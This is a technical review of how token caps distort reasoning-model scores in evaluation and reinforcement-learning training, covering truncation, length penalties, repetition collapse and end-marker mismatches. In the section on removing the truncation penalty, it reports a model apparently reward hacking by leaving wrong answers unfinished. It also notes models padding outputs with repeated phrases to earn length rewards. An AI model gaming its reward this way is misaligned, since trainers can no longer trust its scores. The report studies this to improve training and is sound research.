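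The comparison doesn't support a claim about size, because the 8B model belongs to the Qwen3 generation and the other two to Qwen3.5. The two Qwen3.5 models have nearly identical gaps despite a threefold difference in size. In a small test of 120 questions in the same paper, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 38.3 points, close to the 8B model's 36.2. The newer generation's longer outputs explain the results better than size does.

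Other evidence points in the opposite direction. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open models on programming tasks with a 32,000-token cap. Within Qwen3, the share of outputs that ran out of tokens while still reasoning fell sharply from the 8B model to the 14B and 32B models. However, most of these outputs had become stuck repeating themselves, which is different from ordinary long reasoning under a 512-token cap.

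### Caps that reverse a ranking

Models reach their best scores at different caps, so the choice of cap can decide which model comes first. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four models at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B led GPT-OSS-20B 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS-20B came first at 1,024 tokens with 92.3%, 12 points ahead of the next model. Both leads were statistically significant. On MATH-500, the Llama model led clearly at 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, but GPT-OSS-20B's lead at 4,096 (70.8% to 67.1%) could be due to chance.

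To measure how much truncation contributed, the comparison was repeated using only the questions on which all four models had finished. On GSM8K at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B kept its lead, so the cap didn't create it. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B led on the full set, but Qwen3-32B led on the questions that every model finished. This shows that GPT-OSS-20B's lead on MATH-500 depended on finishing more often. It doesn't prove that Qwen3-32B would win with unlimited tokens, because the shared questions are probably easier than average.

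Guedes de Souza and Panisson also claim that extra tokens can make models overthink and lose correct answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Llama-3-8B went from right to wrong at a higher cap on 19.1% of questions, even when they counted only finished outputs. But the runs used greedy decoding, so an output that finishes under one cap should be identical under any larger cap, unless the model is told the limit. The changes more likely reflect variation between runs, which is also a reason to distrust small leads on this benchmark.

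Rankings can change at much larger caps too. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) varied the cap on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition. Qwen3-235B stopped improving after about 48,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was still improving at its limit of 64,000, and two GPT-OSS models were still improving at 120,000. The GPT-OSS models did worse than the Qwen and DeepSeek models under short caps but overtook them under long ones.

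These scores use the best of up to 5,000 attempts at each part of a problem, so a single finished solution can determine the result for that part. They don't show how often an ordinary attempt would run out of tokens, or whether the ranking would reverse at the same point with only one attempt.

A cap can also exaggerate a difference without reversing it. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, the ordinary Phi-4 model scored 78.92% and beat its reasoning version by about 7 points when the reasoning version had enough tokens to finish. Limiting the reasoning version to 1,024 tokens widened the gap to about 25 points, so the cap accounts for only part of that gap.

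### When partial reasoning is worse than none

A model can score lower with a truncated chain of thought than with none. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens four commercial and open models normally used on AIME problems, then allowed them only a fraction of that number. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of problems using a chain of thought and 53% when told to answer directly. With a tenth of its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17% using a chain of thought and 67% answering directly. Grok 4.1 was an exception and still scored 83% with a chain of thought at a tenth of its usual length.

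The reported percentages all match fractions of 30, which suggests a small sample of 30 problems per condition. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 5 problems with truncated reasoning and 16 without reasoning, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. However, the caps differed between conditions. Each was a fraction of the tokens the model normally used in that condition, so the direct answers probably had far fewer tokens available than the chains of thought.

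Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the model. A simpler explanation is that many truncated outputs contained no answer to score. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Nie and colleagues' data are more useful here because one of their experiments always asked for an answer. Qwen3-8B reasoned for 256 tokens on GSM8K, and then a separate direct-mode pass took the unfinished reasoning as input and used another 256 tokens to answer. This scored 67.6%, compared with 18.0% for reasoning alone and 87.0% for a direct answer without any prior reasoning. In this setting, the partial chain made the answers worse.

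Longer fragments of reasoning can help. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues first had the model answer directly, then let it reason for up to 4,096 tokens on the questions it hadn't finished. If the reasoning was cut off, a separate pass produced the answer. This scored 74.0%, compared with 68.6% for direct answers under a 4,096-token cap. Partial reasoning is therefore not always harmful, and its value probably depends on how far the model had got.

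### A real failure of the system

One could object that these cliffs are not artifacts, because services cap outputs to control cost and delay, and a user who receives no answer doesn't benefit from the one the model would have written later. Nie and colleagues treat the cap as a practical constraint, since an operator has to choose between thinking and direct answering before knowing how long the reasoning will be. Twist and colleagues make a similar point about programming, where a developer may wait through 32,000 tokens of reasoning and receive no code. This happened in more than half of the attempts on several combinations of model and benchmark.

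The objection is correct about what a system delivers. A service that runs Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with a 512-token cap will answer about 57% of GSM8K questions correctly, and its operator should probably turn thinking off. But the same model answers 93% correctly in direct mode, so the lower score can't measure what the model can do. Guedes de Souza and Panisson treat ability within a budget and ability given enough tokens as equally legitimate to measure, which seems right as long as nobody uses one number for both. The distinction matters most when somebody else can raise the cap. A safety evaluator who concludes that a model lacks a dangerous skill because its outputs ran out of tokens has found a limit of the evaluation, which may not apply to another user.

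The objection also depends on the evaluation using the same cap as the service. If a benchmark's default cap is 2,048 tokens and the product allows 32,000, the operator can learn little about either the product or the model from a truncated output.

Raising the cap adds few tokens when most outputs already finish within it. In Verma's sweep, quadrupling the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens therefore increased average use by only about 1%. The increase is larger when the lower cap cuts off many outputs. On MATH-500, doubling the cap from 2,048 to 4,096 raised thinking mode's average use by half, from 1,706 to 2,567 tokens, and its accuracy by 16 points.

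Raising the cap does not fix every failure. Nie and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K and forced an answer from outputs that ran out of tokens. Raising the cap from 512 to 1,024 tokens cut the share of outputs needing this from 13.0% to 1.4%, but accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 63.8%, so most of the remaining errors were unrelated to the cap. In Twist and colleagues' experiment, 94% of the outputs that ran out of tokens while reasoning contained a repeating loop, and more tokens would probably have produced more repetition. A cap sweep can estimate a model's ability only if the score levels off because outputs are finishing, rather than because the unfinished ones are stuck in loops.

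### From a fixed model to a training run

These experiments all use finished models, so they show that a cap can cause a large drop, but not that it caused one in a particular training run. Showing that requires evidence that outputs grew long enough to reach the cap during the run, and that the later checkpoints' scores recover when the evaluator raises it. Varying the cap only on the starting model can't show whether outputs later became too long, and varying it only on the final model can't show when they did.

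Training can reduce truncation. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on the same reasoning problems at several caps. A cap of 32,000 tokens truncated 6.54% of one trained version's outputs, against 22.55% of the base model's. At that cap, the trained version's outputs averaged about 7,700 tokens, down from about 12,100 for the base model. An evaluator who had swept only the base model and assumed that training would lengthen its outputs would have predicted more truncation. Any claim about a training run therefore needs a cap sweep at several checkpoints, with length, truncation and accuracy recorded separately at each.

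## What training records show about length and truncation

Few published training records give the score, output length, truncation rate and cap for each checkpoint. Most developers plot the score and the average length, and only some plot the truncation rate, often under the name "clip ratio". (The same name also belongs to an unrelated GRPO setting that limits how far one update can move the model.)

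Average length is a poor substitute for the truncation rate, because it understates growth most when truncation is worst.

### Jumps that follow a change of cap

Guo and colleagues plot DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME 2024 accuracy and average output length over 10,400 training steps. The lengths come from the training questions, so they don't show how long the AIME outputs were. The description of the training doesn't include a truncation rate or the length cap used for the accuracy curve.

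Both curves jumped at step 8,200, when the training cap doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Guo and colleagues attribute the jump to the larger cap, which is very likely right. The other scheduled change they describe, replacing the reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far, happened every 400 steps, so it fell at steps 8,000 and 8,400, not 8,200.

It is harder to say how the larger cap produced the jump. If outputs were reaching the old limit, part of the rise in length must have come from raising the cap, with no change in the model. For example, if a tenth of outputs were reaching the old limit and would have averaged 45,000 tokens under the new one, the recorded average would rise by about 1,200 tokens at once. Accuracy could also rise at once if the evaluation cap went up at the same step, because AIME answers that had been cut off would start to count. Or the model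 could have learned something new, since long correct outputs now earned a reward they had not earned before. Learning takes more steps than a change of measurement, but a hundred steps of fast learning would also look like a jump on a graph of 10,400 steps.

Running the checkpoint from step 8,200 on AIME under both caps would separate these explanations. If the score jumps without further training, the old cap was hiding ability the model already had.

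A similar experiment with a control run suggests that learning can account for much of the rise in accuracy after a cap is raised. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. One copy had a cap of 16K (about 16,000 tokens) throughout, while the other had a cap of 8K until step 540 and 16K after that. The second copy's response length and AIME 2024 accuracy began to rise immediately after the switch, but took roughly 500 steps to catch up with the first copy's, with accuracy at about 60%. If the higher cap had only let the model finish answers that were previously cut off, accuracy should have jumped and then stayed level.

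In the control comparison, both copies ended at the same accuracy, so the mid-run rise only brought the model to the accuracy that a constant 16K cap also reached. Starting at 8K cut training by about 100 hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero may have been different, because its outputs had been growing towards the old cap, whereas an 8K stage shortens outputs that start out too long.

Changing the length cap during training can put a kink in a curve of length or training score, and such changes are common enough to be worth checking for first when reading a curve. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists the schedules of several small reasoning models. DeepScaleR, an influential early 1.5B model, went from 8K to 16K to 24K. ProRL-V2 continued from a model trained at 8K and 16K, and returned to 8K. In the Skywork project, the 7B mathematics model moved from 8K to 16K at step 740 and to 32K at step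 1,740, while the 32B model went from 16K to 24K.

### A gain that came from finishing

The Skywork mathematics model has the most informative training record under a tight cap. He, Liu and colleagues plot the truncation rate, the accuracy of all training outputs and the accuracy of finished outputs for its first stage, which had an 8K-token cap. About 40% of outputs were truncated at the start. Over the first 100 steps, the truncation rate fell steeply and overall accuracy rose, but the accuracy of finished outputs dropped sharply. The accuracy of finished outputs began to rise slightly only after those steps.

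They explain this with the same decomposition. When truncated outputs score zero, the score is the share of outputs that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those outputs. It can therefore rise while that accuracy falls, if enough additional outputs finish. For example, a hypothetical model that finishes 60% of its outputs and gets 70% of those right scores 42%. If it then finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, it scores 54%.

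Shorter outputs would have let more answers to hard questions finish within the length cap, so the drop in accuracy among finished answers is not good evidence that the model got worse. The published curves don't show how much of the drop came from these additional answers.

With a 32K-token evaluation cap, the model at the end of the first stage scored about the same on AIME 2024 as it had before training, although its average output had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Its accuracy under the 8K cap rose as its outputs shrank to fit, which is the reverse of the constructed cliff described earlier.

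The rise over the first 100 steps of the training curve is thus only an apparent gain in reasoning ability. The model's outputs did become shorter, though, and the rise is a real gain for anyone who has to run the model with 8K tokens.

### How a training cap shortens outputs

Outputs shrank in that first stage because truncated outputs received no reward. GRPO treats them like finished wrong answers, so the model shifts towards outputs that fit within the length cap, even without an explicit length penalty.

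Some trainers use this effect on purpose. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) continued training finished reasoning models with caps of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, and stated the limit in the prompt. They evaluated all the models with a cap of 32,768 tokens. When they tightened the training cap in three rounds, the average output of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574 across four mathematics benchmarks, and its average accuracy went from 56.8% to 57.4%.

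That accuracy partly reflects how they chose checkpoints. From each round, they kept the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on earlier AIME problems was within a tenth of the original. This selection rules out large losses on similar questions, but it can't explain an improvement.

The same effect probably accounts for some of the shortening in *JustRL*. He, Qu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 4,380 steps with a fixed limit of about 15,000 output tokens. Average length fell from around 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000 and stayed there. AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 28% to about 58% on the training curve, though the final results table gives 52.6%. Because the reward contains no explicit length penalty, they say that the model "naturally compresses" its outputs.

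"Naturally" seems too strong. The starting model, which Hou and colleagues also used, averaged 15,484 tokens on AIME when allowed longer outputs, so many of its outputs on hard questions would have passed 15,000 tokens. Those outputs counted as failures. He, Qu and colleagues report length, reward and entropy (how varied the model's choices of token are) but no truncation rate, so the cap's role in the early drop is unknown. Later, when the average was below 5,000 tokens, the cap can't have affected many outputs.

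Anyone evaluating this run's checkpoints at a fixed cap would have seen truncation become rarer as training went on.

### When the pressure to shorten fails

A training cap pushes a model towards shorter reasoning only on questions where at least one sampled output earns a reward. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek distillations with a cap of 4,000 tokens and sampled 16 outputs per question. At the start, nearly half of the questions earned zero on all 16, mainly because every output ran past the cap. GRPO gets no training signal from these questions, which are often the ones that most need shorter reasoning.

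This may explain why a training cap does not reliably limit length on harder questions. After one round of training with a 4,000-token cap, Hou and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 2,709 tokens on MATH-500 but 8,301 on AIME, more than twice the cap. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with a 2,000-token cap averaged 8,232 tokens on AIME. Hou and colleagues see this as a good sign because the models could still think for longer when a problem required it.

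Liu and colleagues got a different result with the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model and the same cap of 4,000 tokens. Their version averaged 3,551 tokens on AIME, and its accuracy there rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. They discarded questions whose outputs all failed or all succeeded and drew new ones until the batch was full, which concentrated training on questions the model solved within the cap only some of the time. They also used about 40,000 training questions, compared with 2,470 in the other study, so comparing the two studies doesn't show why their results differed.

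In the run with the full recipe, output length dropped quickly at first, then rose slowly as the model learned to use all the tokens the cap allowed. Without question filtering, length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. Whether outputs grow to fill a training cap can therefore depend on the rest of the recipe.

Tight training caps can also cause a real loss of accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO, its AIME accuracy fell throughout the run while its outputs became shorter. They evaluated with a 32K cap, so truncation of these shrinking outputs can't explain the decline. They attribute it to how GRPO scales rewards within each group, which becomes noisier when the cap gives zero reward to many responses that might have succeeded. When they scaled rewards across the whole batch instead, accuracy began to recover after about 100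 steps and ended about 3 points higher at a similar output length. Much of the loss therefore came from the training method rather than from shorter reasoning itself.

Hou and colleagues' largest model, QwQ-32B, also lost accuracy, falling from 78.8% to 72.5% on AIME after the three rounds of tightening. The evaluation cap was 32,768 tokens both times. With a small cap, the shorter outputs might well have raised the model's score and hidden the loss.

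### Removing the penalty for truncation

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DAPO* that the usual penalty for truncated outputs adds noise to training, because a sound chain of thought may fail only by being too long. They trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with a limit of 20,480 tokens. Leaving truncated outputs out of the update raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 30% to 36% and made training more stable.

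They later added a gradual penalty. Outputs up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing. Over the next 4,096 tokens the penalty grows in a straight line,

length penalty = (16,384 − length) ÷ 4,096,

until it reaches −1 at the hard limit. A correct answer is worth +1, so one of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 in total. This change took the score from 38% to 41%. Because they added their techniques one after another, each gain depends on what was already in place.

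When He, Qu and colleagues added the gradual penalty to the JustRL recipe, AIME accuracy levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. Entropy fell to less than half its usual level, and they suspect that the model settled on short answers before it had explored enough.

He, Liu and colleagues tested two ways of ignoring truncated outputs under their 8K cap. A hypothetical group of 16 outputs illustrates the difference. Four are correct, six are finished but wrong, and six are truncated.

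| Treatment of truncated outputs | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong but finished | Advantage if truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Keep in the group average, but don't update on them | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Leave out of the average and the update | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 |

In the last row, the model receives a penalty of 0.82 for finishing with a wrong answer and none for running past the cap, so it does better by not finishing when its answer is likely enough to be wrong. When He, Liu and colleagues trained with this rule, finished accuracy rose, the truncation rate climbed steadily, and overall training accuracy fell. They describe this as apparent reward hacking, meaning that the model earned reward without doing what the trainers wanted.

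Of these records, this one comes closest to the effect derived earlier, because the measured score declined as more outputs hit a fixed cap. At 32K tokens, where truncation was rare, the resulting model scored the same on AIME 2024 as the models trained under the other two rules, so the decline at 8K didn't reflect a loss of ability. The decline was gradual, though, and it came from a reward that didn't penalize truncation, not from reasoning that naturally grew longer.

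The conflict with *DAPO* probably comes from how many outputs were hitting the cap. Yu and colleagues started from a base model with a generous limit. If only a few of its outputs ran over, ignoring them would remove some noise and change little else. At 8K, with 40% of outputs truncated, it was mainly the penalty that brought them back under the cap. *DAPO* plots length and reward but not truncation, so this explanation is a guess.

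### A reward that pays for length

Truncation can also rise quickly when trainers reward long outputs directly. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, reproduced an earlier proposal that adds a length bonus to the correctness reward:

reward = length ÷ maximum length + 1 if the answer is correct.

One paper's training run capped generation at 3,072 tokens. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were truncated and benchmark accuracy had fallen badly. The paper plots length, truncation and accuracy, which makes its record more complete than most.

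The reward explains the surge. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 1.33 and one of 2,900 tokens earns 1.94, so the model gains by lengthening a solution almost to the limit. If it runs slightly over, the answer is cut off and it earns 1.00. On a question it can't solve, it earns the most by using all the available tokens, since a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens earns only 0.33.

Xin and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to truncation. Truncation must account for a large part of it, because an output without an answer can't be correct. But they don't report results for the same checkpoints under a larger cap, so the drop could include some real deterioration. They also note that models can collect a length reward by repeating phrases. An output padded this way might reach a larger cap too.

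Xin and colleagues' own alternative gives the most reward to outputs of half the maximum length and subtracts reward as outputs approach the limit, which kept truncation low. Moving the peak shows that similar declines in performance can have different causes. When the peak was at the full maximum, outputs quickly grew to the cap, as they had under the simple bonus. With the peak at a tenth of the maximum, outputs kept shrinking, and performance rose briefly and then declined. Xin and colleagues attribute this decline to a lack of exploration. A rising truncation rate can't explain it, because the outputs were getting shorter.

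Some published drops in accuracy can't be diagnosed. He, Liu and colleagues trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model on the questions used for DeepScaleR. AIME 2024 accuracy improved slightly, dropped sharply after 300 steps and ended where it had begun. The same settings with their own set of questions produced no such drop, which points to the training data. But the different questions could also have changed output length, and the comparison reports accuracy without length or truncation curves, so readers can't tell whether the cap contributed.

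### Where an evaluation cliff is most likely

The table lists the caps and the main measurements for each of these projects. "K" stands for roughly a thousand tokens.

| Project | Training cap | Evaluation cap | Measurements reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (Guo and colleagues) | 32,768, then 65,536 | not given in the main text | length and score curves |
| Skywork 7B mathematics model (He, Liu and colleagues) | 8K, then 16K, then 32K | 32,768 | length and score curves, truncation curve for the first stage |
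| JustRL (He, Qu and colleagues) | 15K | 32K | length, reward and score curves |
| Linear length bonus (Xin and colleagues) | 3,072 | not given in the main text | length, truncation and score curves |
| DAPO (Yu and colleagues) | 20,480 | not given in the main text | length, reward and score curves |
| ThinkPrune (Hou and colleagues) | 4K, 3K or 2K | 32,768 | length and score of the selected models |
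| DLER (Liu and colleagues) | 4K | 32K | length and score curves, share of questions with no reward |

In every project with a known evaluation cap, that cap is about as large as the training cap or larger, so these projects were unlikely to record the kind of cliff this report is about. Their published curves show no such cliffs. The projects all date from 2025 and mostly concern small open models trained on mathematics, so they provide little evidence of how often such cliffs occur elsewhere.

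Training records suggest where to expect an apparent cliff. While many outputs exceed the training cap, the reward favors shorter ones. Once outputs fit, that pressure disappears, and in some runs length grows again. A training cap therefore keeps most outputs on the training questions under that cap, but doesn't keep them under a smaller evaluation cap. The risk of an apparent cliff is greatest when an evaluator keeps an old, small cap while the trainers move to a larger one.

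The Skywork schedule shows how this could happen. If an outside evaluator had tested every checkpoint with an 8K-token cap, the score would probably have risen during the first stage as outputs shrank. After step 740 the training cap went to 16K and later to 32K, and the model's outputs lengthened steadily while its AIME accuracy at 32K improved. The evaluator's truncation rate would have risen again, and the score might have levelled off or fallen while the model was improving. How steeply it fell would depend on the spread of output lengths, which can't be determined from the averages.

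A finished model's scores can vary widely with the number of tokens. Xin and colleagues quote AIME 2024 scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B of 10.0% with about 3,000 tokens and 33.3% with about 8,000, and He, Liu and colleagues measured 55.5% with 32,768. The two lower scores match 3 and 10 correct answers out of 30, so they probably come from single attempts, whereas the highest is an average over 32 attempts. Chance could explain some of the differences, but not the 45-point gap between the lowest and highest scores.

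The choice between the two smaller caps also changes the model's rank. It averages 32.1% over three benchmarks at 3,000 tokens, below the 36.6% of Qwen-Math-7B, a base model without reasoning training. At 8,000 tokens it averages 63.3%, above every 7-billion-parameter model that Xin and colleagues trained.

Matching the evaluation cap to the training cap reduces the risk of truncation but doesn't remove it on harder benchmarks. Hou and colleagues trained a model with a 4,000-token cap, and the same cap at evaluation would have cut off many of its AIME answers but far fewer of its MATH-500 answers.

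## Runs in which truncation signals a real breakdown

In the constructed cliff described earlier, every truncated output would have reached an answer if given more tokens. Real training can instead damage a model's ability to finish. The signs are much the same: outputs suddenly get longer, most of them reach the cap, and the score falls. A high truncation rate therefore doesn't prove that the cap caused the fall.

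### A collapse within 30 steps

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, describe such a breakdown in on-policy distillation. In this method a student model writes its own outputs, and a stronger teacher model guides it token by token. Each token earns

log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token),

which is positive when the teacher finds the token more likely than the student did.

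The reward in this distillation ignores whether the answer is right, unlike the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning from correct answers. Ordinary training usually gives truncated outputs no reward, which shortened the Skywork model's outputs. Distillation doesn't discourage long outputs in this way, so its failures are only weak evidence of how often ordinary reinforcement learning breaks down.

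Luo and colleagues trained the student in each of three student-teacher pairs on about 13,000 mathematics problems. The students were Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the teachers were two different seven-billion-parameter reasoning models. At first, accuracy on MATH-500 rose gradually, while about 50% of the smaller student's training outputs and about 23% of the larger one's reached the cap. Then, within about 30 steps, truncation climbed towards 100% in all three pairs, and the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from near zero to between 30% and 60%. On MATH-500, truncation and repetition jumped at nearly the same step, and accuracy dropped suddenly.

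Steady growth in length could hardly produce a change this fast. If the spread is 0.8, as estimated earlier for Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, outputs would have to become almost seven times as long for truncation to rise from 23% to 95%. Over 30 steps, that means doubling about every 11 steps, whereas the AceReason-Nemotron model's outputs grew at a rate that would double them in about 700 steps.

Luo and colleagues measure repetition by compressing the last 10,000 characters of an output with zlib, a standard compression program. They count the output as repetitive if this text shrinks more than tenfold. Ordinary prose shrinks perhaps two- or threefold, so only heavily repetitive text meets this threshold.

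Nearly all outputs reached the cap, but at most 60% counted as repetitive. Some of the other truncated outputs may have repeated long passages, which compress less well. Others may have been reasoning normally and might have finished under a larger cap, so the cap could still account for part of the drop in accuracy.

Luo and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model and mixing complete worked solutions into the training data. Truncation stayed far lower, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 36.1% over six benchmarks instead of 28.9%. Some of that gain may have come from the worked solutions giving the student more to learn from, rather than from avoiding the collapse. In a separate comparison with a different teacher, the penalty alone raised the average only from 28.0% to 29.7%, and adding the worked solutions raised it to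 35.7%.

### How repetition feeds itself

Once a text has begun to repeat, its next token is easy to predict. Around the collapse, both models became more confident about the student's tokens, but the teacher's confidence rose more. In an invented example, the student gives the next repeated word a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.99, so the word receives a reward of about +0.10. If the student gives a word in a new line of reasoning 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.40, the reward is −0.22. Training then favours the repeated word, even though it adds nothing to the solution.

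Luo and colleagues found that repetitive tokens received higher advantages on average than other tokens throughout training. Early on they were too rare to matter. After the collapse they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of the rest. At those values they would account for roughly 63% to 79% of the total advantage. Each update makes repetition more likely, so the student writes more repetitive tokens for the next update to reinforce. This loop explains why the collapse accelerates, but it is a weaker explanation of what first makes repetition common enough to start it.

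He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleOPD*, saw a similar growth in length with a teacher that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens on hard problems. They capped most students' training outputs at about 32,000 tokens. Truncation and repetition rose in the two students whose training they show in detail. Intern-S2-Preview still improved modestly on the benchmarks, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got worse.

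In one of their examples, a model solved an AIME question but failed to stop, repeating the same self-check 972 times after reaching the correct answer. An extractor that accepts the first boxed answer would mark such an output correct, but one that requires a complete final answer would not.

### Two markers for the same stop

In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a more basic cause of growing length in on-policy distillation. A model family can have more than one end-of-sequence (EOS) token. A base model, trained only to continue text, typically ends with an end-of-text marker, while a model trained further for conversation often ends with an end-of-message marker.

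Their main experiment used a base Qwen3 student and a conversational Qwen3 teacher. Early in training, the student gave its own end-of-text marker a probability of about 0.8 at the end of an output. The teacher also favoured stopping there but put its probability on a different marker. If the teacher gave the student's marker a probability of 0.001, for instance, the student's reward for stopping in the right place would be log(0.001/0.8), or about −6.7.

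The student couldn't easily learn to use the teacher's marker instead of its own, because it gave the teacher's marker a probability of around 10⁻¹¹ and so almost never wrote it or received the reward for it. During training, the probability of the student's own marker fell from 0.8 to nearly zero, and outputs grew until many reached the cap of 7,168 tokens.

Yang and colleagues tried telling the engine to stop at either marker, but this changed almost nothing because the student still didn't write the new marker and training still penalized the old one. Treating the two markers as one action, and adding up their probabilities before computing the reward, did work. If the teacher's total is 0.9 and the student's is 0.8, the reward for stopping is +0.12 instead of −6.7. Length and truncation then came much closer to the teacher's. Two other ways of aligning the probabilities worked about as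 well.

The same correction shortened the outputs of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The Gemma student and teacher had identical lists of valid end markers but had learned to prefer different ones, so comparing their configuration files would not have revealed the problem.

Many of the overlong outputs contained the correct answer early and then continued with redundant text. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy gains could persist even when outputs became severely longer, depending on the prompt and the grader. In such cases the model has really lost the ability to stop, but its score can fall much more than its reasoning ability does.

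Mismatched markers probably don't explain every such collapse. When Yang and colleagues started from a pretrained version of another model, K2-Horizon, even with the correction, length rose again late in the run and the probability of stopping fell to nearly zero. They note that this resembles the collapse Luo and colleagues saw, but the similarity "does not establish a shared mechanism". The timing also differs, since a mismatch penalizes stopping from the first step, while the runs in *Demystifying OPD* were stable before they collapsed.

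The experiments in *SimpleOPD* also suggest more than one cause. He, Lei and colleagues found that the teacher's signal discouraged both the end-of-reasoning and end-of-message markers. Removing that signal on these markers slowed the growth, but truncation still rose sharply later in training. Penalizing drift from the starting model brought truncation almost to zero.

### Outputs that stop before closing their reasoning

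A model can also fail to finish by stopping too soon. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions, with training answers that included explanations but no separate chain of thought. Three of the models mainly stopped reasoning before they answered. The fourth, Olmo-3-7B, kept opening its reasoning field but often didn't close it.

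Twist and colleagues call all unclosed reasoning "truncated", even when the model wrote an end-of-sequence token mid-reasoning, well below the cap. They separate these outputs from those that reached the cap. The table gives both groups as shares of all Olmo-3-7B outputs at the end of training. The cap was 32,768 tokens, including the prompt.

| Reasoning in the training data | Test questions | Unclosed reasoning | Unclosed and reached the cap |
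|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chemistry | 41.8% | 39.8% |
| None | GSM8K | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| Empty reasoning field | Chemistry | 39.1% | 37.1% |
| Empty reasoning field | GSM8K | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Written by a teacher model | Chemistry | 77.7% | 12.1% |
| Written by a teacher model | GSM8K | 78.9% | 0.0% |

When the training data contained no reasoning, nearly all the chemistry outputs with unclosed reasoning had run out of tokens, while nearly all the unclosed GSM8K outputs had stopped early. Training on teacher-written reasoning made early stopping the main failure on both tests. After that training, 78.9% of GSM8K outputs had unclosed reasoning, and none of those had reached the cap.

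Olmo-3-7B answered 96.5% of GSM8K questions correctly before fine-tuning and 41.4% after fine-tuning without reasoning, averaged over two training runs. Only 44.9% of the fine-tuned model's outputs contained complete reasoning, but 92.2% of those were correct, and the product of these two figures is 41.4%. In the run shown in the table, a higher cap could have fixed at most 0.4% of the outputs. An evaluator who counted missing answers without recording why each output stopped might well raise the cap anyway, because the scores look like the effect of a tight one.

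The high accuracy among complete outputs suggests that the model could still reason when it finished, though these may have been the easier questions.

This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Each test used only 256 questions. Twist and colleagues don't know why Olmo-3-7B stopped early. The teacher-written reasoning included closing markers, and the other three models kept their reasoning intact when trained on the same data. The researchers suggest the fine-tuning may have interacted badly with Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning, but didn't test this.

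### What doubling the limit rules out

An evaluator can raise the cap to test whether truncated runs would have reached correct answers. Nohara and colleagues doubled the evaluation context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Truncation barely changed on their four mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy still peaked at an intermediate average length. They ran this check only on versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so it doesn't cover the similar declines they saw in two Qwen3 models.

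For that model, the result rules out the explanation that the versions with the longest outputs scored lower because many of those outputs needed between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens to reach a correct answer.

If accuracy falls by the same amount under caps of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, unfinished outputs may still have lowered the score. An output stuck in a loop exceeds any cap and usually earns nothing, so a training method that produced more loops would lower accuracy equally in both evaluations.

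The stable truncation rates suggest that many of these outputs would never have finished. If 10% of outputs exceeded 32,000 tokens and lengths followed the log-normal curve used earlier, only 1.6% would exceed 64,000 with a spread of 0.8, and 3.1% with a spread of 1.2. Truncation should have dropped sharply if lengths were smoothly distributed, but it barely changed. A separate group of looping outputs could explain this, as could a group of extremely long but useful outputs.

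Nohara and colleagues instead attribute the decline to individual answers becoming more scattered as length increases. They compared ordinary accuracy with "mode accuracy", the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Mode accuracy kept rising with length in many settings where ordinary accuracy levelled off or fell.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right every time, but on the second it gives the right answer four times and the same wrong answer six times. Its accuracy is 70% and its mode accuracy is 50%. A second model, which writes more, gets the first question right seven times and the second five times, and its wrong answers all differ. Its accuracy is 60%, but its mode accuracy is 100%.

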